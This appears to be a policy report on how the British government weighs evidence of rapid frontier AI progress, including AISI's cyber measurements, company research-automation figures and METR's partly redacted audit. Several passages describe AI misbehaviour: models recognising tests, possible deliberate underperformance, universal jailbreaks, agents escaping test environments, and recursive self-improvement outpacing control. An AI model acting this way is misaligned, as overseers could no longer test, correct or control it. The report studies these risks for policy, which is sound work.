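# How Governments Respond to the Speed of AI Progress

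## Why fast AI progress is hard for governments

Governments make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) much as they do on medicines or banks. They gather evidence, consult, legislate and enforce, which takes years, while the most capable AI systems now change within months. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI could outrun human control. He was citing government advisers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) who called themselves "highly uncertain" on the point, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests the most capable AI models for the British government. Burnham therefore had a very grave warning from well-placed advisers, but no estimate of how likely it was to come true.

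### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as opposed to systems that do only one task, such as reading X-rays. In December 2024 the American company OpenAI shared early results from a model named o3. It beat every earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 96 experts. Newer models have since overtaken o3, and a law that listed the frontier models of 2024 by name would now cover the wrong ones.

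A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take programmers an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour, however long the model itself takes. The same model has a shorter horizon at a higher required success rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of Bengio's survey, AI systems could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. These figures describe 2025 models and are already out of date.

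The doubling time is how long such a measure takes to double. Growth from ten minutes to thirty in a year means one doubling about every seven and a half months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that, for cyber tasks AI can complete on its own, AISI first found a doubling time of eight months and, by February 2026, found it to be under five months.

The difference between a doubling time of eight months and one of five compounds. After t months, a horizon with a doubling time of d months has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). A half-hour horizon grows to four hours in two years if d is eight, and to about fourteen hours if d is five. Over a five-year parliament, the growth factors are roughly 180 and 4,100. These are not forecasts, since trends can change, but an official who gets the doubling time wrong by three months can be wrong about the horizon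 after five years by a factor of more than twenty.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which build the next, without human involvement, would change the doubling time itself. A model that writes most of its successor's code while engineers choose the experiments and check the results does not meet this definition. The model would have to design, train and test its successor alone, and the successor would then have to do the same. Associated Press (2026) reported that Burnham told the MPs the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". If it arrived, each generation might shorten the wait for the next, and a trend measured while humans did the research would be a poor guide to later progress.

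### Control, speed and proof

Scholars were writing about the difficulty of governing new technology long before frontier AI existed. The best-known account is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which argues that governments could control a technology while it is young but cannot yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

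This is a dilemma because the same process reveals a technology's effects and entrenches it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects become apparent only as firms turn the technology into products, sell them widely and work them into social and economic life. After those same steps, people depend on the technology.

Frontier AI is already partly entrenched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment. It also describes open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and which nobody can recall after release. Collingridge expected control of an entrenched technology to be expensive, but control of an open-weight model is largely lost once it is released.

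Genus and Stirling complain that writers on innovation tend to quote the dilemma and stop there, when Collingridge himself thought decision-makers could loosen it. His advice was to keep several technical options open, to favour designs that tolerate error, and to favour decisions that a government can later correct at low cost. He preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones that rely on specialised, capital-hungry infrastructure. (The data centres of the frontier companies look a good deal more like the latter.)

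The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. It depends on speed, unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which would arise even with a technology that took fifty years to spread. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, writes that the gap leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful oversight.

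American food law shows how a rule can become obsolete. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. Later tests suggested that about half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at high enough doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could change the statute, and Congress did not act until 1996. Courts can also fall behind. In 2001 American appeals judges ruled on Microsoft conduct that was six years old, and the industry had since moved on to other products.

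In his introduction to the collection that Marchant and colleagues edited, Andrew Askland argues against simply accepting the gap, because a legal principle cannot be applied well to misunderstood facts. A privacy rule that describes last year's technology does not fit current technology. But Askland also says that law must be broad and predictable to be useful, so faster lawmaking is only a partial solution. Companies and citizens could not plan around a statute that changed as often as frontier models do. The examples from food and software also show that the gap exists, but not how often it does serious damage, since general laws against fraud or negligence apply to new technologies with little rewriting.

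Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute and then an adviser to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, said that what kept her up at night was "the relative speed of the technology" compared with the governments that have to respond (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

The third account is the evidence dilemma, which Bengio and other experts describe in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or mitigation may have become impossible, especially if capabilities advance suddenly.

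The experts stopped writing that first edition on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI shared its o3 results, and Bengio added a note saying that the model had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he and many others had until recently thought out of reach. He also noted that there was no public information on how o3 performed in the real world. Evidence of the new capability had arrived before there was much evidence of its consequences.

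The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma but puts more emphasis on the risk of acting early, which can entrench interventions that do not work. Collingridge had a similar worry about bad technologies, which he feared would become too established to remove. The 2025 edition had suggested a partial solution, in which governments and companies decide in advance which measures new evidence will trigger, or require developers to give evidence of safety before release. Both methods depend on tests, which have become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so testers could miss a dangerous capability even when they look for it.

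These accounts overlap, but removing one obstacle would leave others in place. If Parliament could pass a well-drafted law in a day, the pacing problem would disappear, but MPs would still not know what to put in the law. If a government could easily withdraw any AI system overnight, Collingridge's dilemma would largely disappear, because waiting to learn would no longer mean losing control. The evidence dilemma would partly remain, since people could be harmed during the wait. A test that reliably showed what a model would do in the world would resolve the evidence dilemma, but legislation would take as long as before.

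A remedy for one of these difficulties may do nothing for another. For example, a government that blames all its trouble on slowness will speed up its rule-making, but it may just end up sooner with a rule that nobody can yet justify.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Officials have good methods for dealing with many unknowns. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight explained where those methods stop working by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the odds, either from the structure of the situation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, the case is too unlike earlier ones for such a record to exist.

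In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the American research organisation RAND used the term deep uncertainty for situations in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to outcomes, the probabilities to use in it, or the value to place on the results. Of these, disagreement over models and probabilities matters most for AI policy.

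When experts disagree about a risk, officials can struggle to judge whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10 that has probability p. Its expected gain is 10p − 1, so it is worth taking if p exceeds 10%. If one competent expert puts p at 2% and another puts it at 30%, the precaution is worth taking by the second estimate but not the first. Averaging the two does not settle the matter, because the average depends on which experts the official chose to ask.

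Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. Its executive summary doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes an equally wide split over the most serious harms, with some experts placing them decades away and others within a few years.

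Some questions about AI are different. Scams and fake intimate images already have victims, so officials can in principle count them and estimate next year's number. However, the 2026 edition notes that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

### What officials do not know

For ministers, the uncertainty comes down to how fast capabilities will grow, what harm or benefit will follow, and whether safeguards will keep up.

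The inputs to AI development are easier to project than the results. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in 2025 that, if trends held, developers would by 2030 train some models with about 10,000 times the computing power of the largest models of 2023. It named data, chips, capital and local energy supply as possible bottlenecks. Its experts disagreed about whether more computing power would make the systems reliable on long tasks. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister in 2023, later told The Star that when he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year, the pace of development "was surprising even to them". By late 2026 the government's official position, stated in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, was that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That is an overstatement, because some experts had thought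 extremely rapid progress possible, but it fairly describes the government's own surprise.

Even if governments knew how fast AI would progress, they would not know its consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Software owners can use that skill to fix their systems and criminals can use it to break in, and experts do not know which side will gain more. Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for larger losses later. Burnham's government also expects the same models to improve healthcare and speed up growth, so a minister who delays them to avoid uncertain harms could give up those benefits.

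AISI's advisers told the prime minister that they had no reliable evidence that current safeguard techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Getting harmful output from a model now takes more effort than it did, but the 2026 edition reports that users can still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A safeguard that works on one model may fail on the next. Rapid progress with safeguards that kept up could leave a country safer than slow progress without them, so even an accurate forecast of capabilities would not be enough for a minister to judge how much danger to expect.

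## How evidence of rapid progress reaches ministers

Evidence about frontier AI usually starts inside the companies that build it. Government testers and outside evaluators see some of it, scientific panels and security agencies add what they know, and officials then condense it into a briefing short enough for a minister to read between meetings. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by AISI's directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, lay behind Burnham's warning to MPs and was four pages long. Each stage takes time and requires someone to decide what to leave out.

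### What the companies measure

The developers have the earliest data because they can watch their own staff use models that nobody outside has tried. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that agents, which are AI systems that do multi-step work with little supervision, were by then doing three days' work for every day a human researcher worked.

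That ratio measures how much work agents do, not its value, since an agent can spend eight hours on a dead end. OpenAI acknowledged that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics" because research has many bottlenecks. It also said that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

How often the agents finish a job is more informative. In November OpenAI reported that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, relates. The average hides a wide spread. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. For recursive self-improvement the weak spots matter most, because a research project needs all of its parts. If a project consisted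 of five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success and no human to rescue a failure, it would succeed about 2% of the time. (Real agents can retry, so this is too harsh, but it shows how far "nearly half" is from autonomy.)

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude, its family of models, "led". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of the work while a human supervises. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is still striking, but a small increase in Claude's share of the work on many tasks could raise the figure sharply if those tasks had been just below the cut-off for leading.

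Staff at AI companies can also bypass the official figures and appeal to governments directly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) interpreted the employees' letter as implying that the companies are close to fully automating that research. This is hard to reconcile with a 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours. The employees may have been extrapolating from the speed of change, or they may have seen things their employers had not published, and an official in London has no good way to tell which.

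### What government testers get to see

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*), but neither point establishes whether Anthropic had withheld a model.

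In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents.

Even a test before release can come long after a company has started using the model. According to summaries of the AISI letter by the German blog ai-monitor, in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), and by the business magazine Inc. Russia, companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. If a company does this for six months and the relevant capability doubles every 4.7 months, its best internal model on release day will be roughly 2.4 times as capable on that measure as the model it releases (2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4). Even if the public trend is accurate, it would then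 show the company's capabilities as they were six months earlier.

### Measuring the length of a cyber task

AISI's best-known measurement is of how long a cyber task a model can complete by itself. Testers take a set of tasks, estimate how long each would take a human expert, and record which ones the model can finish unaided. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, popularised the general method for software tasks. It fits a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

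p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of that. Plotting each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale gives a line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time.

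In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months. The figure was a headline finding of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. In May it said that the doubling had sped up over time and that the newest models had exceeded both of its earlier trends.

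The drop in the estimate from eight months in November to 4.7 in February could reflect a real acceleration. It could also result from a short series of models, in which one or two strong newcomers at the end can change the slope of the whole trend line. At first, the chart looks the same in either case. The May results favour real acceleration. If the February estimate had been a fluke, one would expect later models to fall back towards the slower trend, but they landed above the faster one.

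AISI calls the set of tasks narrow. DSIT added that the *Trends Report* described what systems do in controlled tests and was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. This caution is reasonable, but a minister who sees an exponential trend will probably still expect it to continue.

The method also requires tasks that the model fails, because testers are looking for the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, testers can't tell whether its horizon is slightly longer than the longest task or far longer. METR reached this point in May 2026, when it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above that. Longer tasks would fix the problem for a while, but somebody has to write them and pay experts to spend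 days on each one to find out how long a person takes.

AISI tried to build a much harder test. Zero Energy, which it built with help from the American security firm SpecterOps, simulates the computer network of a fictional company with valuable research to protect. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without any hints about how to do it. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. Five months is about one doubling time, and the resulting test distinguished one generation of models from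 the next but could not measure further progress.

The test was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had no security staff to notice the intruder. Some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' performance, so it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The findings may be a floor for the models' abilities, but the models could still do worse against a company with competent defenders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break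 into any hardened organisation.

Numbers can also change as they are reported. The Jakarta Post, carrying a news-agency story, says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to complete the attack. Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. Five hours may have been the fastest run, but an adviser who relied on the news-agency story would tell a minister that the attack took about a third of its typical time.

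### Outside evaluators and their blacked-out evidence

Independent evaluators can in principle check what companies report about themselves. The most important attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data and documents. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research.

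This finding implies that AI made Anthropic's progress at least a third faster than it would otherwise have been, and at most twice as fast. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, the gain is 1, and AI accounts for "most" of it, meaning more than half. Without AI's help, the rate would therefore have been below 1.5. The usual summary, that AI has doubled the speed of AI research, gives only the top of this range, though even the bottom would matter a great deal to policy. The finding also covers only one company and only well-specified tasks, which are the easiest kind to hand to a machine.

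METR could not publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of what METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's unpublished version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was technically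 true, but "roughly two" would have been far more informative.

MPs then tried to get the evidence themselves. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter dated 4 December, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted the case against publication, but argued that it was no reason to refuse a confidential copy and asked for one within a week. Byrne's argument seems stronger, because Parliament has long experience of reading sensitive material in confidence and the stated worry was about competitors.

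### Panels, spies and cyber agencies

Scientific panels review research that ministers don't have time to read. The 30 nations at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 backed an international report on frontier AI, which the UK commissioned and AISI's staff supported. DSIT told Parliament that an interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and the full report came out before the Paris summit of February 2025. The work took about fourteen months, and OpenAI's o3 results still came too late for the main text. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited the report in a letter to Parliament that year. He wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and admitted that the government did not know the full extent of those risks.

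A panel's authority comes from the number of experts who sign its report, but getting dozens of experts to agree is slow and pushes the text towards wide ranges and careful wording. The report helps a minister judge whether a concern is respectable science, but it is nearly useless for finding out what a model released last month can do.

Security agencies work faster and see things that scientists cannot, such as actual attacks. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. The government and the head of the NCSC then issued separate public warnings (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). Ministers told business leaders that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, in *AI cyber threats*). The government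 turned test evidence into public advice without waiting for a panel or a consultation. It helped that the advice to companies, to take cyber security more seriously, would have been sound even if AISI had overestimated the model.

The evidence the agencies publish is hard for outsiders to assess. ITPro reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Without the underlying counts, that could mean a jump from one a month to seven or from a hundred to several hundred. Better detection or a greater readiness to blame AI would also raise the number. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recounts that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Their interest doesn't show that they can use AI in these ways,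 and McCallum could hardly publish the intelligence that would show how close anyone had come.

Parliament hears later than ministers do. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, asked to meet AISI. In a letter of 7 September, it complained that nobody had confirmed a meeting until that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). Evidence that arrives on time may still be dismissed. In early 2026, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, anyone who raised recursive self-improvement in Westminster or Washington could expect chuckles and jokes about Skynet, while researchers in San Francisco no longer found the idea funny. By the end of November the British prime minister was using the term "recursive self-improvement" in public.

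### The letter of 29 November

Burnham heard from AI companies as well as AISI. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their own research. AISI's letter is dated the next day. Burnham quoted it to MPs on Monday, and his office published it that afternoon. Some of the letter's evidence also came from the companies, so their account reached him both by telephone and through his own advisers. That doesn't make the account wrong, but the parts of the letter that rely on the companies' evidence don't independently confirm it.

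The letter's most dramatic claim was that recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". The evidence was mainly the companies' own figures on their use of AI for research. According to ai-monitor and Inc. Russia, AISI cited Anthropic's 26% figure and an OpenAI estimate that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. These figures support the claim that companies are automating more research. They do not show how much more they would have to automate before the research needed no humans, and "a lot closer" does not specify an amount. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models.

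METR's study was the only outside check, and it shows how a finding can become broader and more certain when others report it. According to ai-monitor, METR estimates that the companies' models are improving about twice as fast because of AI. METR's estimate covered only one company and well-specified tasks, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI, not all of it, with substantial uncertainty.

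AISI's own work on cyber tasks is better evidence. Its staff designed and ran the measurements and had no product to sell, although they depended on developers for access. The data show fast growth in one dangerous skill. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model can run a research programme, where the work is open-ended and an experiment can take weeks to give an ambiguous answer.

The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody can yet show they will hold for stronger models. The second point is probably the hardest in the letter to dispute, because it is only a claim that proof is missing. It is also consistent with evidence that safeguards are improving. In announcing the *Trends Report*, DSIT said that AISI's testers had once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed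 several hours with a later generation, an improvement of roughly 40 times. They still broke every system they tested.

According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra identified 85% of AISI's test runs as tests, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. If that is accurate, good behaviour in those runs is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Cyber results are less affected, since a model cannot fake breaking into a network, though it could hide an ability by failing on purpose.

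From all this the directors concluded that, "on the current course", AI "could advance faster than" people's capacity to supervise and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". "Could" makes this a possibility, "on the current course" makes it conditional on nobody changing direction, and "highly uncertain" qualifies the directors' belief. British intelligence analysts have a standard scale for such judgements, on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75% and a "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%. AISI's wording doesn't correspond to any range on that scale, so a reader could fairly take it to mean 10% or 60%, and the appropriate response might differ considerably between the two.

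The directors may have had no honest number to give, but they could have told Burnham what to watch for by saying what evidence would change their minds. Inc. Russia reports that they did name some things that might slow progress, listing shortages of computing power and training data and the inability of current models to interpret ambiguous results on their own. It adds that the directors acknowledged in the letter how many of their statistics came from developers' internal estimates.

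The caveats soon weakened as the evidence was reported. To his credit, Burnham read the cautious wording aloud to MPs. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, changed "highly uncertain" to "not certain", a much weaker warning about the quality of the evidence. ITPro reported the conclusion with "could" as the only sign of doubt. 10 Downing Street led its own announcement with the "incredible rate" of progress and quoted Burnham on a "dangerous tipping point".

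The figures in circulation when Burnham spoke differ mainly in who produced them and who could check them.

| Figure | Who measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks doubling every 8 months, then every 4.7 | AISI | Narrow set of tasks; newest models beat both trends |
| Anthropic's models improving at about twice the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
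| Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research, up from under 1% | Anthropic | The company's own models made the ratings |
| Agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | OpenAI | Self-reported; results vary widely by type of task |
| Almost six days of agent work per researcher per day | OpenAI, as ai-monitor and Inc. Russia relay it | Counts work done, not progress made |

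Only the first row is a government measurement, and it gave the British state independent evidence that AI was getting better at hacking very quickly, not that it was speeding up AI research. For the claim that AI was starting to build itself, the state had only the companies' own statements and one partly hidden audit. METR's findings suggest that the companies are broadly telling the truth, but a government that wanted to slow them down, or to defend a decision not to, would be relying on numbers it could not reproduce.

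### How well officials have predicted AI progress

Officials have been making predictions about frontier AI since 2023, so some can be checked. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and admitted they were surprised by the "rapid and unexpected progress" that had led to it, which gave them reason to want better forecasts.

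The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published two papers shortly before the Bletchley summit. One, on the safety and security risks of generative AI up to 2025, judged that digital risks such as cyber-attacks, fraud and impersonation were the most likely to materialise and would have the highest impact. It also judged that over the following eighteen months AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. These judgements have held up well. According to DSIT, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, and people fell victim to scams and fake images, as predicted. The incidents of 2026, in which companies' own agents broke out of their test environments, are harder to class as existing risks, but they came after the period the paper covered.

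The other paper described five scenarios for AI up to 2030. In one, capable but unpredictable open models appear in the late 2020s and cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In another, AI disappoints and improves only gradually. By December 2026 the disappointing scenario looked badly out of date. The unpredictable one looked closer to events, except that Burnham was worried about closed models operating inside their developers' laboratories. The paper's accuracy is difficult to judge, however, because it presented the scenarios as possibilities to plan for, not as forecasts, and five scenarios without probabilities can cover almost any future. They may help a department test its plans, but a minister in 2023 could not have used them to decide which plan to fund first.

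AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), made a riskier forecast in its second progress report. It expected a handful of companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could bring "another significant jump in capabilities". New models arrived on schedule and were better than those of 2023, but the result that startled experts came in December 2024, with o3. The taskforce was right about the direction and roughly right about the date, a respectable record for a new organisation in a field where progress had surprised even the companies.

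AISI's eight-month doubling time, which described past data, held up less well as a forecast. Anyone who had used it to plan for 2026 would have expected a cyber horizon to grow nearly threefold that year, but the institute's next estimate implied almost sixfold growth.

DSIT said in its announcement of the *Trends Report* that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and "helping non-experts succeed at lab work" that would previously have been beyond them. The fear behind such statements is that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. But laboratory work depends on manual skills that a written test does not measure.

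In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in virology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a set of harmless tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

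A minister should hear the trial's limits along with the headline. The percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the group with AI would have made the rates almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI help runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial could not rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, although that gap too could have been chance.

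The participants did their laboratory work between June and August 2025, using the models available then, so the results were half a year old on publication and more than a year old when Burnham addressed the MPs. They count against strong claims about novices using mid-2025 models. They are weak evidence about newer models and no evidence about what AI could do for a trained biologist, who would not need help with basic laboratory technique.

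## How concern became a policy agenda in Britain

Ministers had much of the evidence behind Burnham's November warning months before they treated it as urgent. According to Hansard, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI was researching capabilities that could help AI evade human control. AISI had also measured rapid growth in AI's cyber skills. Yet when a peer asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister answering pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard. New evidence alone therefore does not explain the change between July and November.

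### Why evidence rarely changes priorities

A cabinet can give serious attention to only a few subjects at once, so a warning about AI competes with hospital waiting lists and the public finances. Political scientists have spent decades studying how a subject gets that attention, mostly in the United States.

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that policy depends on three streams that develop largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, perhaps because of a new statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, officials, academics and campaigners work on proposals, sometimes for years, and discard any that look unworkable, too expensive or contrary to the values of the people in charge. The political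 stream consists of elections, changes of government, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window opens when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and it may close within months.

Kingdon also distinguished the list of subjects officials take seriously from the much shorter list of those they are about to decide on. A subject can stay on the longer list for years. On his account, a shock involving frontier AI would probably produce many speeches and meetings, but no new law unless somebody had a bill ready that ministers could accept.

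In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy hardly changes for long periods and then changes suddenly, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. A small group of specialists and officials usually controls a policy area, and a favourable public image protects that control. Such a group controlled American nuclear power while people associated it with cheap energy and progress. When critics persuaded the public to associate it with danger, courts, state regulators and other congressional committees became involved, and the group lost control. The British equivalent would be for the public to see AI as more dangerous and for control of AI policy to move out of the technology department.

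In later work the two authors put more weight on friction, which leads institutions to ignore mounting evidence until policy is badly out of date and then catch up in one jump. If a technology improves exponentially, a government that updates policy only after capability has risen by a fixed amount would soon have to act several times a year. As an invented example, suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles every five months, and the government acts each time capability rises 8 units above the level its policy assumes. The first update comes after about 16 months, the next less than five months later, and the third less than three months after that.

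Thomas Birkland studied such shocks in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, concentrated on a particular place or group, and known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they change the agenda most where organised groups are ready to use them. Congress had argued over an oil pollution law for more than a decade, but passed one less than 18 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Birkland's findings suggest that British ministers would act soon after a shocking AI incident, and would do the most where somebody already had a plan.

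### From Bletchley to the growth plan

Rishi Sunak's government put frontier AI on the agenda in November 2023 but did not introduce a law on it. At the Bletchley summit, developers agreed to submit new models to the new AI Safety Institute for testing. By May 2024 MPs had heard suggestions that some developers had not done so. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, asked the next government to name any company that refused, and to be ready to legislate if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

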